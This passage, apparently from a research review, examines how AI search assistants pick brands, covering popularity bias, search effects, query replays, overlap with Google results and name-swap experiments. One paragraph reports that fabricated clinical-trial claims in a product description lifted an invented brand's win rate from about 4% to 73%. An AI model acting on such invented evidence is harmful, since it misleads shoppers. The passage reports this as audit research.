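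Other evidence points back to the model's memory. In *Some Brands On ChatGPT's Cited Pages Still Got Few Mentions*, Southern (2026) reports on comparison questions put to a logged-out version of ChatGPT. Brands that it rarely named without search also appeared less often when it searched, even when the pages it cited covered them. This suggests that the cited pages alone didn't determine which brands it named. But coverage varies in quality. A page that ranks one moisturiser first and mentions another in a footnote covers both, and the model may have been right to prefer the first.

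Both explanations are probably partly true, to degrees that vary by engine and market. On average, search did not reduce popularity bias for the brands in the Italian audit, but the audit does not show that this was because the models ignored the search results.

### When four in five products change

Jeff Oxford found that search had a much larger effect on individual products. He gave ChatGPT 1,000 requests for product recommendations, running each ten times with search enabled and ten times with it disabled. According to Search Engine Land's *80% of ChatGPT product recommendations change when search is enabled*, 19.8% of the products recommended without search also appeared with it. The products that ChatGPT named in all ten search-off answers carried over least often, at 15.8%, though Oxford had expected them to carry over most often.

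Oxford founded Visibility Labs, an agency that works only on getting companies into AI answers. Its press release *Aftermarket Auto Parts Retailer Grows AI Search Revenue 344% in Six Months* describes a campaign of 20 "best of" articles and comparison posts, 154 new mentions of the client and 129 Reddit comments. Such campaigns are easier to sell if web search can override what a model learned in training. Oxford also found a correlation of 0.4 between how often the cited sources mentioned a product and how often ChatGPT recommended it. This corresponds to 16% of the variance and does not show that the sources caused the recommendations.

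Interpreting the 19.8% requires knowing what share of products carries over between answers when the setting stays the same. Search Engine Land doesn't report this baseline, but its averages are enough to calculate a minimum. Search-off answers averaged 6.2 products each, so ten answers contained 62 product names, of which 21.8 were distinct. The average product therefore appeared in 62/21.8 = 2.84 of the ten answers. If all products had appeared equally often, a product in one answer would have had a (2.84 − 1)/9 chance, or about 20%, of appearing in any other given answer. Some products appeared in all ten, so the true figure is higher.

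If Oxford compared single answers, repeating a question with the same search setting could also have changed up to 80% of the products. If he compared the combined lists from ten answers, repeats with the same setting would have overlapped far more, and 19.8% would reflect a large change.

The products that ChatGPT named every time are better evidence. A product that appears in ten answers out of ten would very probably appear in an eleventh, so chance cannot explain a fall to 15.8%. Search displaced most of the model's most consistent recommendations, possibly because they were out of date. A model may always recommend a particular pair of headphones because reviewers praised them before its training ended, while reviewers on the web now recommend the pair that replaced them.

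Another marketing firm, Graphite, asked ChatGPT 100 comparison questions, each 100 times with search forced and 100 times with search optional (*Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking*, 2026). On some questions, ChatGPT never searched unless forced, so for those the experiment compared web answers with answers from memory. The share of answers naming a given brand or product differed by 20 percentage points on average. The researchers estimated that chance alone would produce differences of 3.4 to 4.1 points. They counted only names that appeared in at least 10% of answers in one of the two settings, so the 20-point average applies to brands and products that ChatGPT mentions fairly often.

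These large changes are compatible with the equal slopes in the Italian audit. Suppose a market has ten popular brands and ten obscure ones. Without search, an assistant recommends four popular brands and one obscure one. With search, it recommends four different popular brands and a different obscure one. Every recommendation changes, but popular brands make up 80% of the recommendations both times. More generally, the difference between the two slopes equals the slope of each brand's change in mention rate against its popularity, so it is zero whenever gains and losses, however large, are spread evenly over popular and obscure brands.

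The results also depend on whether a study counts products or brands. If the assistant replaces last year's running shoe with this year's version from the same company, Oxford's measure records a lost product, while Monaco and colleagues record the same brand. A company can gain or lose most of its recommendations when search is turned on, even if the overall bias towards famous brands in its market doesn't change.

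### Rankings of large and little-known brands

The Italian audit includes only brands that at least one engine mentioned five times, so it provides little evidence about firms the models barely know. Chen and Koudas compared how consistently models rank such firms and large consumer brands. They assembled 20 sets, each with a question and six companies, which were either American internet providers or small vendors of proposal-writing software for architecture, engineering and construction firms. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini evaluated the companies from memory, from live web search or from fixed product profiles, giving 3,480 answers for each kind of evidence.

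Each model chose between every pair of companies and also ranked all six. From the choices, Chen and Koudas estimated one strength score per company with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that company A beats company B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

They then checked how often the scores put two companies in the same order as the full rankings did. For a model with no stable preferences, the orders would match about 50% of the time.

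| Companies | Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large internet providers | ChatGPT's | 75% | 76% |
| Large internet providers | Gemini's | 92% | 89% |
| Small software vendors | ChatGPT's | 64% | about 80% |
| Small software vendors | Gemini's | 67% | about 80% |

Without search, the models already ranked the large providers in a fairly stable order, and adding search barely changed that stability. Search made the order of the small vendors more stable. Kendall's tau between answers to identical prompts about these vendors rose from 0.36 to 0.59, so two answers agreed on the order of about 80% of vendor pairs instead of 68%. A little-known vendor therefore has a reasonably predictable position only when the search finds something about it.

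These figures measure how consistent the rankings are within each condition. A model could produce one stable order from memory and a different stable order with search, and the table would look the same. The similar figures for large providers therefore do not show that the same providers ranked highest in both conditions.

The two models also depended on their sources to different degrees. When the source overlap between two searched answers was 0.1 higher, the tau between their rankings was about 0.125 higher for ChatGPT's model, but only about 0.026 higher for Gemini's. Gemini's rankings seem to depend more on something that stays the same between searches, probably its memory. This fits with its rankings being more consistent without search, with a tau across all the companies of 0.82 from memory and 0.76 with search. Chen and Koudas used small, cheap versions of both models, GPT-5.4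 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and larger versions may contain more information about obscure vendors.

Search can help but not hurt a company founded after a model's training, because the model has no memory of it. Monaco and colleagues propose testing real firms like this with search on. Their average slope cannot measure how much search helps such firms, because it excludes any newcomer that no engine mentions at least five times.

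### When the assistant has search but does not use it

Turning search on lets the engine search but doesn't require it to, and in the Italian audit Gemini searched in only 44% of search-on calls. The rate was 61% when the question stood alone and 37–42% when a persona came first. Gemini answered the other calls from memory, so the comparison between search on and search off was largely between two sets of answers from memory.

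If the search tool changes an answer only when the model uses it, the average change over all calls is 0.44 times the average change in the calls that searched. Dividing by 0.44 therefore gives the average change in those calls. Medical researchers make the same correction when some patients in a trial never take the drug they were offered. Gemini's slope rose by 0.04 when search was available (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10), which the correction increases to 0.09 (about −0.05 to 0.23). The corrected rise is still small compared with the search-off slope of 1.34, and there is no sign that searching reduced the advantage of popular brands.

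Looking only at the calls in which Gemini searched gives the opposite impression. Their slope was 0.95, which is 0.38 below the search-off slope and seems to show that searching made Gemini much fairer. But the slope over all search-on calls was 1.37. If 44% of them had a slope of 0.95, the remaining 56% must have had a slope of roughly

(1.37 − 0.44 × 0.95) / 0.56 = 1.70.

Those remaining calls used no web sources, so on the same questions their slope should have been close to the search-off figure of 1.34. It was apparently much steeper, most likely because Gemini chose to search on questions where popular brands had less of an advantage anyway. Monaco and colleagues warn that this comparison is uncontrolled because Gemini decides which calls search.

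Dilution does not explain the main result. GPT and Perplexity searched in nearly all their calls, and their slopes across all sectors changed by only −0.07 and +0.10. Neither change was significant.

Dilution is a serious problem for the consumer version of ChatGPT. When Graphite's researchers let ChatGPT decide whether to search, it searched for 58% of its answers to their comparison questions. The rate varied greatly between questions, and was 31% when they asked for the best texting service for business. Two shoppers who ask the same question may therefore get recommendations from different sources, one from current reviews and the other from the model's memory. In *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, Vikati and Ong (2025) report that ChatGPT answered a question about travel credit cards by recommending a Bank of America card, and hours later recommended a Chase card from its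 training data.

Companies that monitor their brands in AI answers may not see this variation, because some tracking tools force a search every time. Graphite found six questions for which ChatGPT did not search once in 600 ordinary answers. When a popular tracking tool collected 18 answers to the same questions, ChatGPT had searched for all of them. A moisturiser company using that tool might pay to be mentioned on the cited pages while its customers receive answers written without a search.

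Forced and optional search are both legitimate tests. Forcing search measures how the sources affect an answer when the model reads them. Leaving search optional measures what ordinary users see, provided that the experimenter also reports how often the model searched.

### What else changes with the switch

Search-on answers can draw on the model's memory as well as on retrieved sources, so the test does not simply compare memory with sources. OpenAI states that when ChatGPT decides which products to show, it considers data from merchants and other providers, as well as responses the model generated before looking at any new search results. For these shopping results, turning search on therefore adds sources to the model's own suggestions rather than replacing them.

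Answer length also changes. In Oxford's test, ChatGPT recommended 5.2 products per answer with search and 6.2 without. Even if both answers had ranked the products identically, the shorter list would have dropped about one product in six. Some of the products missing from the answers with search may simply have been at the end of the longer list.

What "search on" does can also change between two dates. Profound, a company that tracks brands in ChatGPT, labels each recommended product according to whether it came from a web search or from a product feed, the structured catalogue data that ChatGPT uses for shopping. Search Engine Journal reports that feeds supplied a small share of the recommendations in Profound's tracking before 10 July 2026 and the majority afterward. Of 687 companies, 450 lost at least a third of their visibility in shopping results within days, and 67 gained at least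 a third. An experimenter who ran the search-off questions in June and the search-on questions in late July would have mistaken some of this change for an effect of search. Monaco and colleagues avoided the problem by making all their calls on one day.

ChatGPT may draw on different search systems even on a single day. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* describes a test in which Chris Green collected 9,946 searched answers to 1,000 prompts and read the internal labels attached to their sources. A system labelled Labrador was the main supplier of sources in 88.1% of the answers, and other systems supplied the rest. The cited sources changed when ChatGPT switched between systems, but the finished answers did not show which system it had used.

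The sources an assistant uses also vary by model. In another article, Southern reports that ChatGPT's default model relied more on review sites and media outlets, while the premium GPT-5.4 relied more on companies' own product and pricing pages. For GPT-5.4, 75% of the cited websites did not appear in Google's or Bing's results for the same prompt. Search could thus help a small firm with an informative website on GPT-5.4 but do little for it on the default model.

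Most of the academic evidence comes from APIs, where an experimenter can switch search off completely. The ChatGPT app sets search to "Auto" by default, which does not provide a search-off condition because the model may still search. Keeping only the answers produced without a search brings back the selection problem that distorted Gemini's slope.

The app may also add instructions that a bare API call lacks. Monaco and colleagues sent no such instructions and list this as a limitation. In *AI visibility tracking*, Pandurangi (2026), who founded the visibility-tracking company ThriveStack, reports an overlap of about 24% between the brands returned by the API and those returned by the app. This figure needs the same kind of baseline as Oxford's. When Schulte and colleagues repeated tests on one engine, the answers shared only 33–48% of their brands. If the two measures are comparable, much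 of the gap between the app and the API is ordinary variation, but the rest is large enough that a search effect measured through the API may not hold in the app.

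## What the assistant's own searches reveal

A finished answer shows a few links, but not the queries behind them or the pages the assistant found but did not use. If a moisturiser is missing from the answer, the search may never have found a page about it, or the model may have read about it and recommended something else. Some programming interfaces return a record of the search along with the answer, which researchers can use to tell these two cases apart.

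### Replaying the questions

Chen and Koudas started with answers from routine monitoring. Their platform sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to three engines every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026. The questions suited one client, a fibre internet provider, and covered topics such as speed, pricing and customer support. ChatGPT and Gemini ran small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Perplexity ran Sonar. Over the 90 days, the engines gave 143,249 answers with 396,188 citations.

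These answers showed which pages the engines cited, but not which other pages they had retrieved. The researchers therefore sent all 651 questions to the same ChatGPT and Gemini models 13 more times, on 11 days up to 7 October. For each ChatGPT answer, they recorded the queries the model wrote, the list of pages returned, and the pages the answer cited. One search call usually contains about four queries, and ChatGPT's search system pools and reorders their results into a single list. A page's rank is its position in that list. The results about rank apply only to ChatGPT, because Gemini's interface returns the queries and the pages used but no ranked list, and Perplexity could not be replayed.

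A replay is informative only if it behaves like the original collection. Of the pages ChatGPT cited in the replay, 59% were also cited in the last 14 days of the collection. Within the collection, citations recurred at a similar rate, 65%. ChatGPT's decisions about when to search also matched. For questions where it did not search in the replay, the original answers had no citation in 83.1% of cases, compared with 7.1% for questions where it did.

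All 22,315 URLs that ChatGPT cited in the replay appeared in its search results, so the model did not supply links from memory. However, it named brands that none of the cited pages mentioned.

### From 26 pages to three

ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. A good reranker would produce this pattern by putting the most useful pages first, but so would a model that tends to cite whatever it reads first. A separate experiment with shuffled sources showed that part of ChatGPT's pattern comes from the order itself.

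Chen and Koudas downloaded the pages ChatGPT consulted and compared the cited ones with the others in the same list. At equal rank, a brand's own page had 1.71 times the odds of being cited. If an ordinary page had a 20% chance, a brand's page at the same rank would have about 30%. Comparison pages had 0.34 times the odds, which would turn 20% into about 8%, and Reddit threads had 0.30 times. ChatGPT often consulted both kinds of page without citing them. An article comparing five internet providers may therefore influence the recommendation without appearing among the links.

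### What "explains 32%" means

When Chen and Koudas compared pages only with others on the same website, pages with a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box or an author's name had no apparent advantage in citations. Companies that sell advice on visibility in AI answers often recommend adding these features. Pages with them do get more citations in comparisons across websites, but the features are most common on websites that engines cite often for other reasons.

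Across 6,178 pages on 362 websites, fourteen page features explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. Two measures from the replay, how often ChatGPT retrieved a page and how often the page was in the top five, explained 32% (95% interval 24 to 42%).

"Explains" has a narrow statistical meaning here. Without any other information, the best guess for how often ChatGPT cited each page on one provider's website is the website's average. The variation is the sum of the squared errors in those guesses. Using each page's retrieval record to improve the guesses reduces that sum by 32%, and using the page's features reduces it by 2.8%. The researchers took logarithms of the citation counts first, so the difference between 50 and 100 citations counts about as much as the difference between 5 and 10.

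Shuffling the retrieval records at random among each website's pages reduced the share they explained to 0.05%, so the 32% is not a by-product of the calculation. In a second market, software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, retrieval explained 30% and page features 10%, but that analysis had only 629 pages, too few to establish that retrieval explained more than page features.

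Retrieval has a built-in advantage in this comparison because ChatGPT cites only pages it has retrieved. The comparison does not show why some pages were retrieved and others were not. A page's content may be what got it retrieved, and on any given website, pages with titles and paragraphs that closely matched the questions received more citations. The 32% is also a share of the variation in citations between pages, so it does not mean that 32% of an engine's favouritism towards a brand comes from retrieval.

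### How the model's prior enters the search

Chen and Koudas switched search off and recorded the brands and websites in each model's prior for every question. They then looked for these names in the replay. ChatGPT wrote a brand into its queries in 67% of cases when the brand was in its prior for that question, and in 11% of cases otherwise.

Websites in the prior also ranked 1.38 times higher in ChatGPT's lists, roughly the difference between tenth and seventh place. At equal rank, they had 1.60 times the odds of being cited. Of ChatGPT's citations, 47% went to websites that the model had named without searching. Some websites are relevant to almost any question about home internet, so the researchers also matched each question's citations with the prior for a different question. The share was still 25%. Only the remaining 22 percentage points are specific to what the model recalled for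 the question at hand.

How often an assistant adds brands to its queries depends on the engine and the market. ChatGPT added a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28% of its home-internet queries, while Gemini did so in 5%. For construction-industry software, ChatGPT did so in only 3%. Its model contained little information about the vendors in that market, and named the ones the researchers tracked for only 2 to 16% of the questions. ChatGPT instead took vendors' names from its first results and then searched for them. The model's prior can therefore help a large internet provider before the search begins, while a small software vendor has to appear in the results first.

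Because of these follow-up searches, only the brands in the first search must have come from memory. Monaco and colleagues could isolate that search for GPT-5.5 because its interface returns searches in order. Among the travel brands GPT mentioned in its answers, the share that appeared in the first search rose from 7% for the least popular fifth to 45% for the most popular. In insurance, it rose from 1% to 8%. Another 34 to 39% of the brands GPT mentioned appeared only in later searches, so counting every branded query as evidence of memory would exaggerate its role.

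The percentages for the first search also leave out brands that GPT searched for but did not mention. If GPT drops many popular brands after reading about them, a search helps a brand less than the 45% suggests.

The choice of queries clearly affects the sources. In the comparison of search-on answers, pairs with similar queries also had similar sources and brands, even with the brand names removed from the queries. The results for buyer personas in the same audit support this. Pairs of GPT answers to the same question had an average source overlap of 0.39 when the persona was the same, and 0.074 less when it differed. Adjusting for query similarity reduced this gap to 0.030, so differences in the queries accounted for over half of the persona's effect on GPT's sources. They also accounted for over half of the effect on Gemini and about 85% on Perplexity.

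### Does the prior cause the recommendation?

Chen and Koudas propose a causal chain in which the model writes a brand it learned about in training into a query, the search finds pages about the brand, and the model cites those pages and names the brand. Their data show an association at each link, but they call the whole chain a hypothesis because a brand's fame could confound it. For example, a search could easily find a large internet provider even if the model had learned nothing about it in training.

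One way to reduce this problem is to compare repeated answers to the same question. A brand's fame hardly changes from one run to the next, so it cannot explain why the brand appears in one answer and not in another. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, used this design on 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini that his company, Aiso, had collected for brands it monitors. He selected questions where the brand's own website was among the sources in some runs but not in others, and kept only runs where the assistant's search queries did not name the brand. When the website was among the sources, the brand's mention rate was 40 percentage points higher on GPT and 49 points higher on Gemini.

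This is better evidence than a comparison of famous and obscure brands, but the direction of causation is still uncertain. An assistant may select a provider first and then add a link to its website, in which case the recommendation caused the citation. Branded queries have a similar problem. If the model happens to recall a provider before it searches, that could lead to both the query and the recommendation, even if the retrieved pages made no difference.

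An experiment could test whether naming a brand in a search query makes the assistant more likely to recommend it. Whenever the assistant wrote a brand name into a query, software would delete the name at random, with a 50% chance, before sending the query to the search system. The same model would then answer from the pages returned. Because the deletions were random, any difference in how often the model recommended the brand would be an effect of the name in the query. The experimenter could also insert names at random into queries that had none, to see whether an obscure brand would gain as much as a famous one.

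Testing the first link requires changing what the model has learned. An experimenter could train several copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and retrain, on text about different invented brands. The copies would then search the same documents, which would include equally good pages about every brand. The experimenter would assign brands to copies at random, so fame could not confound the result. The experimenter could also give each copy the pages that another copy had found, which would supply all four values in the earlier notation, M(1,S1), M(0,S1), M(1,S0) and M(0,S0), without masking names.

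Xiao and Yu ran a similar experiment with fictional documents. They gave the model a hypothesis before it searched a collection with balanced evidence for a right and a wrong answer. Suggesting the wrong answer reduced accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied greatly between models. But because the hypothesis was in the conversation, the model could copy its words into the query, and the search system ranked documents by those same words. The researchers could not tell whether the model preferred one side or had only repeated the hypothesis's wording. Training the preference into the weights would keep that wording out of the conversation.

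They also told the models to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis, or to open at least one source for each candidate. Opening more opposing evidence did not necessarily make the answers more accurate. An experiment on brands would therefore need to measure the final recommendations as well as the pages retrieved.

### Being found and being recommended

Jack and colleagues audited about 37,000 runs and separated two ways a brand can miss out. They put 215 commercial questions from 19 sectors to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at low and high reasoning effort. For every brand in a question's sector, they recorded whether it appeared anywhere in the search record, whether the answer mentioned it, and whether the answer recommended it.

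The table gives the results for Claude at high effort. The last column is the product of the first two. It is approximate because the second column also counts brands that appeared in the answer but not in the search record.

| Brand level | Found, per relevant question | Recommended once found | Recommended overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 77% | 40% | about 31% |
| Established challengers | 60% | 47% | about 28% |
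| Mid-market brands | 23% | 35% | about 8% |
| Specialists | 8% | 25% | about 2% |
| Regional companies | 3% | 13% | about 0.4% |

Claude recommended a category leader roughly 80 times as often as a regional company. Most of this gap arose before the model chose between the brands it had found. Leaders were about 26 times as likely to appear in the search record, but only about three times as likely to be recommended once they appeared. Across all runs and models, 48% of the specialists and 52% of the regional companies never appeared.

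Among the brands that did appear, the leaders' advantage depended on the model. GPT-5.4 mini at high effort recommended 34% of the specialists it found and only 25% of the leaders. This does not show that the model favours specialists, because a little-known payroll company probably appears mainly for questions that fit it unusually well, while a famous one appears for almost every payroll question, including ones it suits poorly.

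Some of the difference in how often brands are found is also justified. The researchers counted a question as relevant to a brand if it concerned the brand's sector, even if the buyer was in another country. A French accounting firm should rarely appear when an American asks about accounting software. Regional companies did appear much more often when the question specified their home region. The 3% therefore reflects both sensible geographical filtering and any bias in the search results or the model's queries.

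The stages show where a brand dropped out but not why. If the search found a brand but the answer left it out, the brand may have been a bad match for the buyer, or the list may have been full. Jack and colleagues point out that identifying the cause would take an experiment, such as publishing new third-party pages about some of the specialists and comparing those specialists with the ones that got none.

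Follow-up questions did little to bring up the missing brands. In 750 simulated conversations, a second model played the buyer and questioned GPT-5.4 mini over four turns. The buyer mostly asked about brands from the first reply, and specialists and regional companies were still missing almost as often as before. The simulated buyer rarely gave the assistant a reason to look for less obvious options, though a real buyer might ask for them.

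### Google's results as a stand-in

Most auditors cannot see an assistant's search record, and they can use Google's results instead only if the assistant retrieves roughly the pages that Google shows. Otherwise, when the assistant recommends a brand that is missing from Google's first page, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the recommendation came from the model's memory.

Chen and Koudas found that running an assistant's own queries through a public search engine returns few of the pages the assistant used. They sent the queries to Google and Bing within a day or two of the replay, using an American location. Only 0.7% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were in Google's top ten, and 0.5% were in Bing's. 97% of the pages were absent even from Google's top 50. Gemini uses Google Search to find its sources, but only 5.6% of the pages it cited were in Google's top ten.

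ChatGPT's sources and Google's results overlapped much more by website than by page. About half of the pages ChatGPT retrieved came from websites in Google's top 50. For example, ChatGPT might read a provider's page about installation while Google shows the same provider's page about prices. Google's results can therefore give some indication of which websites an assistant might use, but very little indication of what it read there.

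*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found more overlap in a broader set of 11,500 queries from December 2025. It compared the pages from ordinary Google results, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average Jaccard overlap with Google's first page was 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini. For short shopping queries taken from Amazon, both averages were 0.08. Random variation between runs cannot explain such low values, because two runs of the same query overlapped by 0.46 on Gemini, 0.66 on AI Overviews and 0.78 on ordinary Google.

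For source lists of about nine pages each, an overlap of 0.16 means that roughly a quarter of Gemini's sources were on Google's first page, far more than the 5.6% in the replay. The two studies used different Gemini models, nearly a year apart, and different kinds of question, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from a change at Google. The figure for one engine and date is therefore a poor guide to another, but in both studies most of the sources were missing from Google's first page.

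Overlap is also low when websites are compared instead of pages. Chen and colleagues put 1,000 questions such as "rank the best laptops" to four assistants and compared the websites they cited with those in Google's top ten. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. For more than half of the questions, GPT-4o and Google had no website in common. These figures exaggerate the disagreement when an assistant cites only a few sources. An assistant that cites three websites, all among the ten websites in Google's results, scores only 30%.

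In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) measured what share of an AI search engine's source websites were missing from Google's results for the same query. On average, 53% of the websites behind an AI Overview were outside Google's top ten results and 27% were outside the top 100, so extending the list to 100 results recovers about half of the missing websites. AI Overviews are Google's own product, and other companies' assistants may differ more from Google's results.

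An assistant's search results can differ from Google's without being unusual or biased, because no ranking, including Google's, is a neutral standard. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google with Bing using rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top of two lists. Google and Bing scored 0.14, lower than Google and AI Overviews (0.23) or Google and Gemini (0.21).

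Using Google as a stand-in can also hide a simple reason for a publisher's absence. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including Consumer Reports and The New York Times, that both ordinary Google and AI Overviews returned for at least 20 queries but that Gemini never cited. All 21 had a website setting that tells Google not to use their content to train future Gemini models or as a source for Gemini's answers. An auditor who compared only Google's results with Gemini's citations might have wrongly attributed the publishers' absence to a preference in the model's weights.

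If an engine's interface returns the pages it retrieved, those pages are the right baseline for judging how the model used its sources. A comparison with Google results can still show a company whether its position in ordinary search carries over to AI answers, but not whether the assistant retrieved pages that mention the company.

### The same question on the same day

Even a record of the assistant's actual searches describes only one run. When Chen and Koudas replayed a question twice on the same day, ChatGPT's queries overlapped by an average of 2.7%, and its cited pages overlapped by 15%. If each run has four queries, two runs that share exactly one have an overlap of 1/7, or 14%, so the average would be about 2.7% if one pair of runs in five shared a query and the rest shared none. Differently worded queries can mean the same thing, which helps explain why the cited pages overlapped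 more than the queries.

Small changes to the question's wording can add to the variation. Grossman and colleagues edited queries without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "what is" with "what's". The rank-biased overlap between the sources of two AI Overviews fell from 0.69 for identical queries to 0.49 for edited ones. Gemini's sources barely changed beyond their usual variation. An experimenter who compares two brands by putting their names into a question should therefore keep the rest of the wording identical.

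An assistant can report the same search query and cite the same websites in two answers but still recommend different things. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over four days in July 2026, asking each of 200 questions 50 times per engine in each of two countries. Two answers to the same question put different items first 32% of the time. The average rank-biased overlap between two ChatGPT lists was 0.73, and it was 0.82 when both the reported query and the cited websites matched.

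An auditor who sees the brand change while the query and websites stay the same cannot attribute the change to parametric bias. The same website can supply different pages, the model generates text partly at random, and the companies may be running experiments on their users. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also note that the visible queries and sources are an incomplete record of what the engines did.

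### Drift over ten weeks

Citations vary a great deal from one answer to the next, but each page's total over many answers is fairly stable. Chen and Koudas counted each page's citations separately on odd and even days of the 90-day collection, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.82. A page with a 10% chance of citation each day will collect about nine citations in 90 days, and one with a 1% chance will collect about one. An auditor can therefore estimate how often an engine cites a page by counting its citations over many runs.

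Those chances change over time, however, and odd and even days cannot reveal this because both cover the whole period. The researchers therefore divided the 90 days into two-week windows and measured how much of the variation between pages of the same website was common to two windows:

| | Two weeks later | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

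Within a single window, 63 to 67% of the variation was repeatable. Most of the pattern that distinguished heavily cited pages from rarely cited ones on ChatGPT had therefore disappeared after ten weeks.

The pages used by AI Overviews change faster than ordinary Google results. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, AI Overviews had 18% of their pages in common with the first run, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. A provider that paid for coverage on the pages an assistant cited in June could find that it was retrieving other pages by September.

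The timing of a replay therefore affects how much it can explain. Chen and Koudas ran theirs after the collection had ended, and its retrieval records explained 42% of the variation in citations from the collection's last days but only 14% from its first two weeks. A replay run during the collection would probably have explained more than 32% over the whole period. An auditor who wants to know why an assistant recommended a brand in June should save the queries and retrieved pages in June, because a replay in September may return different sources.

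## Changing brand names while the sources stay fixed

A fixed-source test can show whether a brand's name changed the assistant's recommendation. A replay can show that the assistant read a page about a brand and then recommended something else, but not whether the name made the difference. In a fixed-source test, the experimenter gives the model the same documents every time and changes only the brand names in them. The model does not search during the test, so retrieval cannot cause a change in its answer. In the earlier notation, the test holds S constant and measures M(1,S) − M(0,S).

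### One trial, step by step

One of the 24 questions in the name-swap experiment by Monaco and colleagues is about which running shoes to choose. The researchers took five product pages from the official websites of brands that the engines in their audit had often mentioned when answering this question. They kept the full text but removed menus, reviews and related products. In a preliminary run, four models ranked the five pages. The researchers chose the page whose average rank was closest to third, which was from ASICS, as their target because it had room to move up or down.

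They then replaced every name on the ASICS page with a placeholder, including the names of the shoe and its technologies, the product codes and the web address. They filled in the placeholders differently to create several versions of the page, identical except for the names. One version used ASICS and its real shoe. Another presented the shoe as an invented model from Kervino, a fictional brand. Others attributed it to Nike, which people in Italy search for on Google more often than ASICS, or to Mizuno, which they search for less often.

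The model received the question and all five pages, each headed by its web address. The message described the pages as results for the question, in random order, and asked for an answer with citations, followed by a complete ranking. If the target ranked third as ASICS and fourth as Kervino, the real names raised it one position in that pair of trials.

One pair is weak evidence, because rankings also vary by chance and with the order of the pages. The target's average rank was 3.27 when it came first in the message and 3.54 when it came last. The researchers therefore used ten orders that put every page in every position equally often, and ran each order twice. With 20 runs for each combination of 24 questions, five sets of names, four wordings of the target page and four models, this produced 38,400 rankings. The models were the three from the audit, with search off, and DeepSeek-V3.2.

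### What a real name is worth

A page's rank is one plus the number of rivals above it. The target's average rank was 3.21 under its true names and 3.65 under invented ones, a difference of 0.44 positions. Because there were four rivals, the true names put the target ahead of each one in about 11 more rankings out of 100, on average.

| Change to the target page | Positions gained | 95% interval |
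|---|---|---|
| True brand and product instead of invented ones | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| True brand instead of an invented one, both with an invented product | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Less-known real brand instead of an invented one | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Better-known real brand instead of a less-known one | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |
| Rewritten text instead of the original | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

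Brands gained positions under their true names on every model, from 0.24 on DeepSeek to 0.57 on GPT, and in every sector, from 0.26 in sport to 0.68 in fashion and beauty. The gains varied by question and, with the original wording, exceeded 1.3 positions for a Montblanc perfume, Allianz Direct's car insurance and the tour operator Veratour. The average gain stayed between 0.39 and 0.49 positions when any single question was left out.

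### Familiar brands and famous ones

Even little-known real brands did better than invented ones, but famous brands did not do measurably better than little-known ones. The experiment therefore found familiarity bias without clear popularity bias. The gap in fame was large enough for a difference to show, since people searched for the better-known brand about 240 times as often, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

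But Google searches measure a brand's general fame, which may have little to do with the product in question. For car rental, the better-known brand was Renault, a carmaker, and the less-known one was Thrifty, a rental company. A model might reasonably give Thrifty more weight on that subject. The interval also includes popularity effects of up to 0.22 positions, half the size of the main result.

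Models may also prefer brands other than the most famous ones. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and, separately, to recommend some brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. For example, the models most often named Nike as a running shoe brand but picked Brooks, and most often named Google as a search engine but picked DuckDuckGo.

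Parikh traced this shift in three open models whose developer had released a copy after each stage of training. Each model chose between the brand that models usually name and the brand they usually pick. The probability of choosing the usual pick rose by 11 to 24 percentage points during preference training, the stage in which a model learns which of two answers is better, although the training data for that stage contained almost no brand comparisons. The results show that parametric bias need not favor the best-known brand, but they do not show how these models would rank product pages, because the models answered from memory.

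Popular brands' clear advantage in the Italian audit may arise mostly before the model compares any pages, because these brands are easier to recall, appear in more search queries and have more pages for the search to find. This fits the audit of 37,000 runs described earlier, in which category leaders gained most of their advantage before the model chose among the brands it had found.

### Better wording and invented evidence

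Monaco and colleagues also tested whether a company could make up for an unknown name with better writing. GPT-5.5 rewrote each target page in three styles: with a clearer structure, in more fluent prose, and in a more authoritative tone. The researchers kept a rewrite only if its numbers and placeholders were unchanged, its length was within 15% of the original, and DeepSeek found no facts added or removed. Each style gained about 0.02 positions, and the interval rules out an average gain above 0.05.

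Other experiments found large effects of wording, but they changed what the text claimed. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou paired a real skincare brand with an invented one that had identical specifications. The invented brand normally won about 4% of these comparisons. When its description cited a made-up clinical trial and collaboration with dermatologists, it won 73%. Claims that the product was about to sell out raised its share only to 12%. The editorial framing that shifted rankings in Alhamoud's tests may also have given models apparent reasons to prefer a product, whereas polishing the same facts does not add such reasons.

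### Revealing every name at once

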